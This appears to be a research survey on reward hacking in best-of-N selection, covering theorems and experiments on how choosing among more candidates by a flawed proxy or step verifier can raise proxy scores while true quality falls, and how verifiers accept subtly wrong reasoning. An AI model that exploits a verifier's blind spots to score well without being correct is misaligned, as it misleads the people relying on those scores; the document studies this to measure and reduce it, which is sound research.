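Khalaf and colleagues have a theorem about the shape of the curve, which they title "Inevitability of Reward Hacking". Let θ be the setting that controls how hard a method selects, such as N, and let p_θ(x) be the density of the method's output, where x is the percentile of the proxy score. The theorem makes three assumptions:

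- Raising θ shifts the output towards higher scores. More exactly, for any θ₁ < θ₂, the ratio p_θ₂(x)/p_θ₁(x) strictly increases with x.
- The derivative of ln p_θ(x) with respect to θ is continuous in x and strictly increases with x.
- True quality is bounded and never negative.

Best-of-N satisfies the first two. The ratio is (N₂/N₁)u^(N₂−N₁), and the derivative is 1/N + ln u, and both increase with u. The theorem's conclusion is that expected true quality either moves in one direction as θ increases or has exactly one turning point. This allows four regimes, which Khalaf and colleagues distinguish by how true quality changes with the proxy score at the two ends of the ranking:

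| Regime | At the lowest scores | At the highest scores | Effect of selecting harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Quality rises | Quality rises | Always helps |
| Reward hacking | Quality rises | Quality falls | Helps, then harms |
| Reward grokking | Quality falls | Quality rises | Harms, then helps |
| Immediate decline | Quality falls | Quality falls | Always harms |

A decline does not always come, despite the title. According to the theorem, there is at most one turning point, and whether there is one depends on the verifier. A perfect verifier meets every assumption and is in the first regime, as is a verifier with normal, independent errors.

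The lowest scores also matter less than the table suggests, because they would determine whether quality rises or falls at first only if N could start near zero. For right-or-wrong answers, Yano and colleagues show that going from one candidate to two helps exactly when a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time.

Even the claim of a single turning point is too broad. Suppose that answers scoring between the 50th and 90th percentiles or above the 99.9th are correct, and all others are wrong. Best-of-N is then right 40% of the time with one candidate, 61% with three, 5% with 50 and 63% with 1,000. Accuracy rises, falls and rises again, although true quality is bounded and never negative. The proof wrongly applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with θ.

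Gui and colleagues prove that the curve of expected quality against N has no more turning points than the curve Q of quality against percentile. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, so does expected quality, and once an extra candidate stops helping, no later one will help. If Q never falls, expected quality never falls either. They also warn that a benchmark average can have several turning points even if each question has only one, for instance when quality peaks at a small N on easy questions and at a large N on hard ones.

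### How much harm can a given average error do?

In practice, nobody knows the whole curve Q, but developers can estimate a verifier's average error. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) examines what a given average error guarantees about the selected answer. It defines ε² as the squared difference between the verifier's score and true quality, averaged over the generator's own answers to a question. The regret is how far the selected answer's expected true quality falls below that of an answer from π*, a hypothetical better source of answers.

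The guarantee depends on how often the generator produces the kind of answers that π* gives. If π(y) is the probability that the generator gives answer y, the coverage coefficient is

C = E[π*(y)/π(y)], averaged over answers y drawn from π*

Suppose π* gives only correct answers, in the same proportions as the generator. If the generator is right with probability p, then C = 1/p, so a generator that is right 1% of the time has a coefficient of 100. Unlike coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct candidate), the coefficient doesn't depend on N, and a higher value is worse because it means good answers are rarer.

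Huang and colleagues prove that for any selection method, and any C from 16 up to the largest value the generator allows, there is a case with mean squared error of at most ε² and a coefficient of at most C in which the regret is at least

¼ √(C ε²)

With C = 100 and a typical error of ε = 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, that is a loss of 0.25. No selection rule can avoid it in every case, because a verifier with a small average error can still make large errors on rare answers. If all of its errors fall on 1% of the generator's answers, a typical error of 0.1 overall is consistent with an error of 1, the entire scale, on each of those answers, and they may be the ones worth finding. The bound describes the worst case, though, and a verifier with the same average error can do much better on an actual problem.

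For best-of-N, Huang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the regret. With quality on a scale from 0 to 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

C/N + √(N ε²)

provided that N is somewhat larger than C. The C/N term shrinks as N grows, because the candidates are more likely to include a good answer. The √(N ε²) term grows because best-of-N can make any given answer up to N times as likely as it was under the generator. The mean squared error of the selected answer's score can therefore be up to N times the overall average. Past some N, the extra exposure to verifier errors can outweigh the benefit of finding better answers.

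An upper limit that rises with N doesn't prove that quality falls, but Huang and colleagues also show that for any large enough N there are problems on which best-of-N loses about √(N ε²), even though good answers aren't rare. N has to be large enough to find good answers but small enough to avoid inaccurate scores. Even with the best choice of N, the loss can be proportional to ε^(2/3), whereas the lower bound for all methods is proportional to ε. For ε = 0.001, these are 0.01 and 0.001, before constants.

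This disadvantage largely disappears when answers are simply right or wrong. Huang and colleagues prove that a well-chosen N then brings best-of-N close to the best possible guarantee. They suspect this is why their alternative method often did little better than best-of-N in their tests.

### What average error says about the highest scores

A low average error offers useful protection when N, the number of candidates, is small. In the 95th-percentile example, treating each percentile as an estimate of quality gives a mean squared error of 0.0475. With four candidates, the expected size of the error in the winner's score is therefore at most √(4 × 0.0475), or about 0.44. With 22 candidates, the limit exceeds 1, the length of the whole scale, so it no longer rules out any error. Keeping the limit below 0.1 with 1,000 candidates would require a root-mean-square error, ε, of about 0.003.

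Beyond small N, the location of the errors matters more than their average size. Suppose a verifier makes the opposite mistake, so that true quality equals u above the 5th percentile but the lowest-scoring 5% of answers are perfect. Its mean squared error is also 0.0475, and it also ranks about 90% of random pairs correctly, so neither metric distinguishes it from the verifier with errors at the top. Yet best-of-64 returns answers with an average quality of 0.98 using this verifier, compared with 0.04 using the other.

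Real verifiers may be easier to judge than such examples suggest. Gui and colleagues analyzed public data in which 13 reward models scored 32 answers per question on five tasks. In six of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, all on the coding benchmark MBPP+, the top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than the average answer. This measure of the top eighth was a very good predictor of where using fewer candidates would help (area under the ROC curve 0.983, where 1 is perfect), but ordinary pairwise accuracy was not meaningfully worse, at 0.972. In this data, the reward models that failed on their top-scoring answers generally ranked answers poorly overall.

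With only 32 answers per question, however, the data can't show problems that appear only at much larger N. If a verifier is wrong about the 0.1% of answers it scores highest, the error can change expected quality by at most 1% of the quality scale for best-of-10, but by up to 63% for best-of-1,000. A random test set of 1,000 answers would contain about one of those answers.

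## How much quality is lost in experiments as more candidates are drawn?

In theory, the chosen answer can keep improving, level off or get worse as N grows, and experiments have found all three. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues reported an early example of decline, using a verifier with 6 billion parameters on grade-school math word problems. They trained it on solutions written by a GPT-3 model of the same size, 100 for each of about 7,500 problems. On new problems, accuracy rose as the number of solutions the verifier chose from increased to 400 per problem, then started to fall. They suggested that the risk of finding wrong solutions that fool the verifier eventually outweighs the benefit of a larger search.

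Another of their experiments may help explain why the verifier could be fooled. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, and verification helped even when the verifier was much smaller than the generator. Cobbe and colleagues inferred that the verifier may often rely on coarse signs of quality instead of checking the solution thoroughly. Such signs can separate typical good solutions from typical bad ones but still fail on a rare wrong solution that has all the signs of a good one. Drawing 100 solutions already gave most of the benefit, so there was little practical reason to draw enough to approach the decline.

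### Measuring the decline with a gold model

Tracing such a curve for open-ended requests takes a lot of human labor, because people have to rate the winners at every value of N, over many prompts, and the differences between neighboring values are small. In 2022, Gao and colleagues replaced the human raters with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as true quality. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Best-of-N then picked answers by proxy score, and the gold model scored the winners.

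The gold score first rose and then fell as N increased. To describe the curve, Gao and colleagues measured selection by its KL divergence, ln n − (n − 1)/n for n candidates, and defined d as the square root of that number. The gain in gold score over a single random answer closely followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here α determines how fast quality rises at first, and β determines how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. The derivative α − 2βd is zero at d = α/(2β), where the gain peaks at α²/(4β). The gain falls back to zero at d = α/β, twice the distance of the peak.

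Gao and colleagues found this formula by trying out different curves, so a good fit to the data they used to choose it would be weak evidence that it was right. They chose it after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, a divergence of about 6. They then used it to predict the results of a new experiment with up to 60,000 candidates, a divergence of about 10, before running the experiment. The formula predicted the gold scores well.

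The formula implies that the decline is slow, because KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Suppose the peak is at 100 candidates. The formula then gives these gains:

| Candidates | KL divergence | Share of the peak gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 66% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 92% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 92% |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 74% |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 56% |

Drawing ten times as many candidates as the number at which quality peaks loses 8% of the gain, about as much as drawing only 16. It would take around 5 million candidates to bring quality back down to that of a single random answer. So if real verifiers behave like these proxies, a developer who overshoots the peak mostly wastes computation. The greater danger may be that nobody notices the overshoot, since the proxy score keeps rising.

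Larger proxies gave better results. α and β changed smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count, so the researchers could predict the peak gold score for a proxy of a given size. A generator with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion, because its answers were better to begin with. But the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both generators, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. The larger generator didn't produce more answers that exploit the proxy, although a stronger generator might be expected to. Two sizes are not enough to establish a trend, however.

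### What does more preference data buy?

Proxies also improve with more training data, but Gao and colleagues found that with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, more data raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation. Training four times on the same comparisons left the gold score unchanged, while training once on four times as many comparisons raised it substantially. Gao and colleagues could not find a formula for the effect of data as clean as the one for model size.

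Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, true quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the verifier learns from M comparisons, and selection may use a KL divergence of at most K. They prove that the expected gain over an unselected answer is at most

σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The formula combines two separate limits. The first comes from selection itself, because a small KL divergence doesn't allow the system to favor rare, excellent answers very strongly. The second comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a new prompt. The comparisons carry no information about any other answer, so they can't support a larger gain than picking the best of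 those 2pM. Whichever limit is lower applies, however cleverly the developers train the verifier.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues updated the gold-model experiment, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The training data contained 300,000 comparisons, 300 for each of 1,000 prompts that people had typed into a chatbot comparison site. For each proxy, they found the value of N, up to 8,192, that gave the highest average gold score on 128 new prompts. That peak gain grew in line with √ln M. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation between training sets of different sizes, compared with 80% for a square root of M and 57% for a straight line in M.

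The exact form of the curve is less certain. For the smallest proxy, ln M fitted almost as well as √ln M, at 99.0%, and slightly better when the researchers added noise to the labels. For the two larger proxies, the advantage of √ln M was clearer when the labels were free of noise. The researchers always used 300 comparisons per prompt, so increasing M also increased the number of prompts, from two in the smallest training set of 600 comparisons to 1,000 in the largest. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of more comparisons from the benefit of more varied prompts.

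Returns diminish steeply under either form. If the gain were exactly proportional to √ln M, 500 times as much data would raise it by 40%, and a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion to double the gain. The fitted curves include a constant, so the measured percentages differ, but each tenfold increase in data still adds less than the one before.

Adding preference data increases the useful number of candidates much faster than it increases quality. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow in step with ln(pM). For best-of-N, K is close to ln N − 1, so the recommended N grows in proportion to M, and ten times as much data would justify about ten times as many candidates. This may be optimistic. The best gain they prove achievable has √M in place of the M in the upper limit, because ranking a set of answers reliably takes many comparisons. On that basis, ten times the data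 would justify only about three times as many candidates.

The theoretical limit also levels off once K exceeds ln(1 + 2pM), and it never falls. Under the model's assumptions, harder selection would never worsen the average result if the verifier scored each answer by its expected quality given the comparisons. A decline like the one Gao and colleagues measured therefore means the proxy does worse than its data allows, for example by extending a pattern from its training data to answers where the pattern doesn't hold.

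Random labeling errors had surprisingly little effect. When Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment with random errors that changed about a third of the 300,000 labels, the peak gain still grew slowly with M, although the fit was looser. Real annotators also make systematic errors, such as preferring longer answers, and those errors don't average out with more data.

### Why did one verifier keep improving and another stall?

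In two older experiments on competition mathematics, researchers got very different results but reported no marked decline in quality. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues drew 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems and compared a step verifier, an outcome reward model and a majority vote as ways of choosing among them. The step verifier was best at every number of solutions, and its lead widened as the number grew. When choosing from all 1,860, it picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems.

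The step verifier also did best on 234 questions from recent exams in calculus, chemistry, physics and mathematics. Choosing among 100 solutions, it was right on 72.9% of the questions, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for the majority vote. The outcome reward model did worse than the vote on the calculus, chemistry and physics exams. In calculus, it scored 68.9% and the vote scored 80.0%.

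A likely reason for the step verifier's robustness is how the researchers chose its training data. They sent human labelers solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current verifier. This corrects mistakes at the top of the ranking, where best-of-N is most sensitive to them. In smaller experiments, the researchers estimated that choosing these convincing wrong solutions made labeling about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing solutions at random. The step labels themselves also helped. When small verifiers were trained on identical solutions, those given step labels chose better among 500 candidates than those given outcome labels.

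However, the conditions were favorable because the verifier was trained on solutions from the same generator, to problems from the same collection as the test. The result is good evidence that a decline isn't inevitable at 1,860 candidates, but weaker evidence about a verifier that a developer downloads and applies to a different generator.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew 10,000 solutions from Llama 3 models for each of 128 problems from the same mathematics collection. They chose among the solutions by majority voting, best-of-N with an existing general-purpose reward model, and weighted voting with that reward model. Accuracy levelled off at around 100 solutions with all three methods.

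For the smaller Llama model, coverage kept growing, from 82.9% with 100 solutions to 98.4% with 10,000. Over the same range, the most improved of the three selection methods went from solving 40.5% of the problems to 41.4%. The extra 9,900 solutions per problem added a correct candidate for about 20 more of the 128 problems, but that method solved only about one more.

A verifier could in principle find a correct answer that appears once in a thousand solutions, which a majority vote cannot do. To check whether correct answers came from sound reasoning or lucky guesses, Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions with correct final answers from a set of easier problems. More than 90% had sound reasoning, even on problems that the generator rarely solved. The correct candidates were therefore mostly real solutions, and the reward model failed to recognize them.

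A curve that looks flat may still be rising slowly. With a perfect verifier, the chance of failing a problem shrinks exponentially with the number of candidates. Yano and colleagues show that with an imperfect verifier it can shrink much more slowly, as a power of that number, even if correct answers eventually dominate the highest scores. But solving one more problem out of 128 with a hundred times the computation is hard to distinguish from no improvement.

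### Results with 128 candidates in 2026

*AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compares five existing step verifiers, outcome reward models and a new verifier on the same tests, with 32, 64 and 128 candidates. The table gives the accuracy of the step verifiers and the new verifier on MATH500 (the 500 competition problems that Lightman and colleagues used) and GSM8K (the grade-school problems from Cobbe and colleagues).

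| Verifier | GSM8K: 32 / 64 / 128 | MATH500: 32 / 64 / 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 94.5 / 94.7 / 95.4% | 65.2 / 69.4 / 70.2% |
| Skywork-PRM | 92.5 / 92.7 / 93.4% | 61.6 / 66.2 / 65.6% |
| Math-Shepherd | 90.0 / 89.2 / 89.6% | 66.6 / 66.6 / 66.6% |
| EurusPRM, stage 1 | 70.0 / 66.3 / 62.5% | 38.8 / 36.0 / 33.8% |
| EurusPRM, stage 2 | 66.0 / 62.1 / 57.5% | 36.0 / 31.8 / 31.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues' 4B verifier | 93.0 / 92.6 / 93.3% | 73.8 / 76.2 / 79.0% |

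Depending on the step verifier, results improved, levelled off or got worse as more candidates were drawn. The Qwen verifier kept improving. Skywork-PRM levelled off on MATH500 after 64 candidates, and Math-Shepherd was flat from the start. Both EurusPRM models got worse each time the number of candidates doubled, and on GSM8K they lost 7.5 and 8.5 percentage points between 32 and 128 candidates. Changes of a point or two on 500 problems could be chance, but the EurusPRM losses are too large and consistent for that.

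The EurusPRM models were already the weakest verifiers on both benchmarks at 32 candidates, so if they ever helped, their decline must have started with fewer. This fits Gui and colleagues' finding that such failures mostly affect verifiers that are generally poor at ranking. Math-Shepherd's results suggest that this pattern isn't fully reliable. It had the highest MATH500 score of the five existing step verifiers at 32 candidates, but was more than three points behind the Qwen verifier at 128. On a third benchmark, made from Chinese university entrance exams, its accuracy fell from 43.1% to 39.3%.

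Larger verifiers didn't always select better answers. An outcome reward model with 70 billion parameters reached only 55.4% on MATH500 with 128 candidates, far behind the Qwen step verifier with 7 billion. Zhang and colleagues built a verifier with 4 billion parameters that does much more work per candidate. It checks each solution from the problem to the answer and back again, and it can run Python code to check calculations. Its accuracy on MATH500 was still rising at 128 candidates. Because the researchers designed this verifier and chose how to run its competitors, its lead is less informative than the differences among the existing verifiers.

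Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026), in *From Correctness to Utility*, also report a verifier that benefits from large sets of candidates. They trained it to predict how much a piece of reasoning raises the chance that small models will solve the problem. In tests with up to 128 candidates from four generators, its advantage over other verifiers was clearest with many candidates, while majority voting often stopped improving. Its results also kept improving with more candidates from a 32-billion-parameter generator, which was larger than any model used to make the verifier's training data.

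A verifier that raises accuracy with one generator can lower it with another. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, tested a step verifier trained on human labels from Lightman and colleagues' dataset. They averaged the MATH500 accuracy of the solutions it selected over five values of N, from 8 to 128. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, selection raised accuracy from 43.6% for a single solution to 57.2%. With a smaller reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, it lowered accuracy from 51.6% to 46.0%. The average doesn't show whether accuracy rose at smaller N before it fell.

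These experiments don't show how common declines are, because researchers choose which verifiers to test and often want to demonstrate a remedy. For example, *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) supports its case for a more cautious method by reporting that performance with ordinary best-of-N rises and then falls on GSM8K. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) looked for the same problem in image generation and found little of it with up to 128 candidates.

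### Can a gold model stand in for people?

The experiments by Gao and by Aouad and their colleagues give the smoothest curves, but they measure agreement with another reward model, the gold model. They capture the error that comes from training a proxy on limited data with limited capacity, but not the difference between the gold model and the people it replaces. If the gold model overrates long or confident answers, a proxy will learn to do the same, and those answers will be scored as improvements. The loss as people would judge it could then be larger than the measured loss and start at a smaller N.

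The bias could also go the other way. In both studies, the gold model was larger than every proxy, so some of its judgments may have been too intricate for the proxies to learn. People's preferences might be simpler in some respects, and a developer can use a verifier larger than the generator. Gold-model studies are therefore better evidence of the curve's general shape, and of which way model size and data move it, than of how many candidates a particular product should draw. Aouad and colleagues list tests with human preferences as future work.

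In their smaller mathematics experiments, Lightman and colleagues used their large step verifier instead of human labelers to label training data for other verifiers. Those labels could contain errors, but the researchers measured accuracy by checking the final selections against known answers, not by using the large verifier.

### Do correctness and preference tasks behave alike?

Declines occur in both kinds of task, but the curves probably differ. An essay's quality can rise by small amounts over a wide range, and in the gold-model experiments the average rises and falls smoothly. An answer to a mathematics problem, however, is either right or wrong. Selection can barely improve results on problems the generator nearly always solves and can't help with those it never solves, so only the problems in between can change the average much. This makes the curve more likely to level off.

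A flat average can also hide large changes. If going from 100 to 1,000 candidates fixes the answers to 5% of problems and spoils the answers to another 5%, the benchmark score stays the same, even though over-optimisation has replaced right answers with wrong ones in the second group. In a preference task, a flat average might instead mean that all the answers stayed about as good as before.

Mathematics and preferences also differ in their training data. An answer key can label any number of mathematics solutions automatically and consistently, so developers can search for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly and train on those. Preferences have no answer key, so each new comparison needs a person or a model that imitates one, and if √ln M is the right law, each comparison helps less than the last. This difference may partly explain why Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and Math-Shepherd, which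 were built for mathematics, did much better on MATH500 in the tests by Zhang and colleagues than every outcome reward model, including the one with 70 billion parameters. Checking individual steps doesn't guarantee an advantage, though, since the two EurusPRM models, which are also step verifiers, did worse than all of the outcome reward models.

However, correctness benchmarks miss some of the harm. Nearly all of the mathematics results above count a selection as a success if its final answer is right. If a verifier increasingly favors polished but faulty reasoning that still reaches the right answer, its score does not drop, but a student who reads the solution or a system that reuses its steps would be worse off.

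## Why do step verifiers give high scores to wrong reasoning that looks right?

Step verifiers accept many wrong steps, even when the mistakes are ordinary. They can therefore miss a wrong answer, although they check every step and at least one step must be wrong.

Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBench*, built a benchmark to measure this. They took correct solutions from PRM800K, the collection of human step labels that Lightman and colleagues released, and had GPT-4o rewrite them to contain errors. The benchmark has 83,456 labeled steps across 6,216 problems. Some wrong steps contradict an earlier one or leave out a necessary condition, while others look correct but contain a subtle alteration. Agrawal and colleagues list the results for five verifiers:

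| Verifier | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 30.7% |
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 50.9% |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 73.9% |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 58.2% |

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (Qwen-PRM-7B) accepted nearly all the right steps, but also 69% of the wrong ones. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, its selections kept improving as the number of candidates rose to 128. ThinkPRM and GenPRM write out their reasoning before they judge a step. GPT-4o's result is hard to interpret because GPT-4o also wrote the errors.

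These numbers somewhat overstate the problem because PRMBench counts redundant and circular steps as wrong. Such steps make up roughly 27% of the wrong steps, and training a verifier to look for false statements does little to make it reject them. But even if Qwen-PRM-7B accepted all of them, it must also have accepted about 58% of the other wrong steps.

### Training data in which most steps are right

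Agrawal and colleagues partly attribute verifiers' tendency to approve steps to the training data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of steps are correct, but only 14.2% of whole solutions are, because one wrong step makes the whole solution wrong. A solution that first goes wrong at its eighth step contributes seven correct steps and one wrong one.

If a step has no features that help distinguish correct steps from wrong ones, the cross-entropy loss is lowest when the verifier's score equals the share of such steps that are correct. That share is about 0.73 here, well above a pass mark of 0.5. A score below 0.5 requires features that are at least 2.7 times as common among wrong steps as among correct ones. A garbled calculation may have such features, but a fluent step with one subtle error looks much like a correct step. The verifier can score that step far too high even if the score is accurate on average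 for steps that look like it.

A verifier does lasting harm to best-of-N selection when it can't distinguish right steps from wrong ones. Scoring steps too high in general wouldn't do harm by itself. If every step's score rose by the same amount, the minimum and last-step rules would still pick the same candidates, and a pass-or-fail system could correct for the increase with a higher pass mark.

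The table mixes these two problems. If a verifier guessed at random, the share of right steps it accepted and the share of wrong steps it rejected would add up to 100%. The total is 126% for both Qwen-PRM-7B and GenPRM-7B. By this rough measure, the two verifiers separate right from wrong about equally well and differ mainly in what *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) calls strictness, the overall tendency to accept or reject steps. Song and colleagues found another strict verifier, Skywork-PRM-7B, which accepted 30% of right steps and rejected 80% of wrong ones. So label imbalance may explain why many verifiers approve too much, but it can't be the whole reason they make mistakes. Faulty labels also contribute, since automatic labeling can credit a wrong step if the model later corrects itself, as *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) illustrates.

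### How one overrated step lifts a whole solution

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) trains step verifiers on the principle that a solution is only as sound as its weakest step. A verifier that overrates a single wrong step can therefore give the flawed solution the highest score.

Suppose a solution has nine correct steps that each score 0.95, and one wrong step. If the verifier gives the wrong step 0.10, the solution scores 0.10 under the minimum rule and 0.06 under the product rule, and loses to almost any other solution. If the verifier gives the wrong step 0.90, the solution scores 0.90 and 0.57, which is enough to beat a correct solution with nine steps at 0.95 and one unusual step at 0.80.

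The PRMBench rates suggest how often this might happen. Take a system that passes a ten-step solution only if Qwen-PRM-7B accepts every step, and suppose that the verifier's mistakes on different steps are independent. The chance of passing is then:

| Wrong steps in the solution | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 62% |
| 1 | 45% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 5 | 13% |

The system is good at removing solutions with many errors, but it passes a solution with one error nearly three-quarters as often as a correct one. Passing therefore multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by only 1.4. If a fifth of the candidates are correct and the rest each contain one wrong step, false positives limit accuracy to about 26%.

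GenPRM-7B's stricter judgments would raise that ceiling to 33%, but a correct ten-step solution would pass only 0.15% of the time. The system would need about 1,100 draws on average to find a solution that passes. Agrawal and colleagues argue that false negatives mainly slow selection down, but the delay can be prohibitive for long solutions when a single rejected step is enough to reject the whole solution.

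### Training on pairs of steps

Agrawal and colleagues propose a training method called PRISM (Precision Ranking for Improved Step Modeling). Instead of predicting whether a single step is correct, the verifier compares two possible next steps for the same partial solution, one right and one wrong. If their scores are r⁺ and r⁻, training minimizes

−ln σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The paired loss has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss for training on human preferences, and it depends only on the gap between the scores. Suppose the right step scores 0.85 and the wrong one 0.80. Cross-entropy heavily penalizes the wrong step's high score. If that step is mostly sound reasoning with a slip at the end, this may also lower the scores of similar steps that are correct. The paired loss instead widens the gap between the two scores.

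PRM800K yields only about 26,000 such pairs. To get more without paying for labels, Agrawal and colleagues take a later step from the same solution and use it as the wrong choice at an earlier point. In a solution to a quadratic equation, for example, the final root is correct for that problem, but it isn't a valid next step before the algebra that leads to it. This brings the total to about 220,000 pairs.

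Training then starts with the pairs that the verifier already separates well and moves on to closer ones. PRISM discards pairs in which the verifier scores the wrong step higher, because Agrawal and colleagues consider them too difficult to learn from reliably. Discarding them may stabilize training, but it also removes the clearest examples of the errors that best-of-N exploits. The added pairs are also limited, because their premature steps teach the verifier to notice gaps in the reasoning rather than false statements.

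On PRMBench, the method reduced false positives considerably:

| Version of Qwen-PRM-7B | Wrong steps accepted | Right steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.3% | 4.3% |
| Ordinary loss, 132,000 pairs | 67.0% | 6.0% |
| Paired loss, 12,000 pairs | 61.1% | 7.1% |
| PRISM, 132,000 pairs | 47.1% | 12.7% |

The second row shows that the extra data did little without the paired loss. In a separate comparison on identical data, the false positive rate was 67.3% with the ordinary loss and 61.8% with the paired loss.

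Some of the improvement comes from greater strictness, because the verifier also rejected three times as many correct steps, but the rest seems real. In the ten-step example, PRISM raises the odds multiplier from 1.4 to 1.9 and the ceiling from 26% to 32%. However, a correct solution would pass only 26% of the time, down from 62%.

### Does a better benchmark score mean better selection?

PRISM's gains were much smaller on ProcessBench, which uses errors that models made on their own. For this benchmark, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, collected 3,400 solutions from 12 language models and had mathematicians mark the first wrong step in each, if there was one. A verifier must find that step or conclude that the whole solution is correct. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions, e, and its accuracy on correct ones, c:

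F1 = 2ec/(e + c)

On natural errors, PRISM mostly made the verifier stricter. On competition problems from the MATH dataset, the verifier located the first error in 72.6% of flawed solutions, up from 67.0%, but recognized only 82.0% of correct solutions, down from 91.1%. F1 is the harmonic mean of these two rates, so a verifier that approves everything scores zero, however many correct solutions the test contains. F1 fell slightly on the MATH problems, from 77.2 to 77.0, and more on the harder problems from OlympiadBench, from 66.7 to 64.8.

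Even so, Agrawal and colleagues report that PRISM improved best-of-N selection, with gains of up to 33% across tests on 100 competition problems and a set of coding tasks. The gains were especially large when a Llama model wrote the solutions, even though the verifier comes from the Qwen family. This is encouraging because developers often apply a verifier to a generator it wasn't trained on. However, the method that Agrawal and colleagues call best-of-N is really weighted voting, which is less sensitive to a single overrated solution, so the results don't show how well PRISM would protect ordinary best-of-N.

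Song and colleagues found almost no relationship between step verifiers' PRMBench scores and their accuracy in selecting solutions (rank correlation −0.05). They had seven verifiers each choose among eight solutions by QwQ, a reasoning model, on two mathematics benchmarks. PRMBench scores ranged from 47.0 to 65.5, but accuracy ranged only from 72.7% to 75.1%. Math-Shepherd had the lowest PRMBench score but the second-highest accuracy.

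Song and colleagues conclude that the verifiers often pick solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. ProcessBench shows that such solutions are common on hard problems. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the mathematicians found a wrong step in 3.5% for grade-school problems, 18.8% for MATH problems and 51.8% for problems from the olympiad collection Omni-MATH. A verifier could therefore do well on a test that checks only final answers even if it is poor at finding wrong steps.

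A simpler possible explanation is that the order of the seven verifiers is mostly chance, since they selected solutions almost equally well. The test also used only eight candidates, so it provides little evidence about the rare, highly overrated solutions that matter when N is large.

### Do larger verifiers miss fewer errors?

On PRMBench, a tenfold increase in model size made little difference. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 68.2 overall, and the 7-billion-parameter version scored 65.5. On statements altered to look correct, they scored 71.2 and 69.1. Human volunteers scored 83.8 overall.

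*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test, built from 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for recent olympiad-level problems. Mathematical experts spent over 500 hours labeling the 1,860 steps in these solutions. The models made the errors themselves. Most of the problems asked for a proof or another open-ended response, so on those a verifier couldn't rely on knowing the final answer.

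| Verifier | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 87.1% | 28.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 89.5% | 22.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.4% | 10.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 93.1% | 57.3% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 94.5% | 61.7% |
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% |

The larger Qwen verifier rejected fewer wrong steps than the smaller one. Llama-3.3-70B approved almost everything, while gpt-oss-20B, a reasoning model less than a third of its size, rejected more than half of the wrong steps. Pandit and colleagues observe that how well a model catches errors roughly tracks how well it solves hard problems. In one proof, Gemini made a general claim but established it for only one input, and an open verifier with 36 billion parameters accepted the step without mentioning the gap.

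The step rates are a little unfair to the Qwen verifiers, which are designed to find the first error, because Hard2Verify also counts every step that builds on an earlier error as wrong. For selection, it matters more whether the verifier flags any step in a flawed solution. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B flagged at least one step in 78% of flawed solutions, but also in 44% of correct ones. GPT-5 did so in 94% of flawed solutions and 14% of correct ones. If a fifth of the candidates were correct, these rates would imply ceilings of about 39% for the Qwen verifier and 77% for GPT-5. Both are rough estimates, since only about 40 of the 200 solutions were entirely correct.

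Extra reasoning helped verifiers more than repeated checking. Raising gpt-oss-120B's reasoning effort from low to high increased its balanced score for judging steps from 61.5 to 74.6. But when Pandit and colleagues took a majority vote over as many as 16 quick judgments by gpt-oss-20B, it did no better than a single judgment. Voting can remove only errors that most of the judgments don't share, so it can't correct a mistake that the model makes nearly every time.

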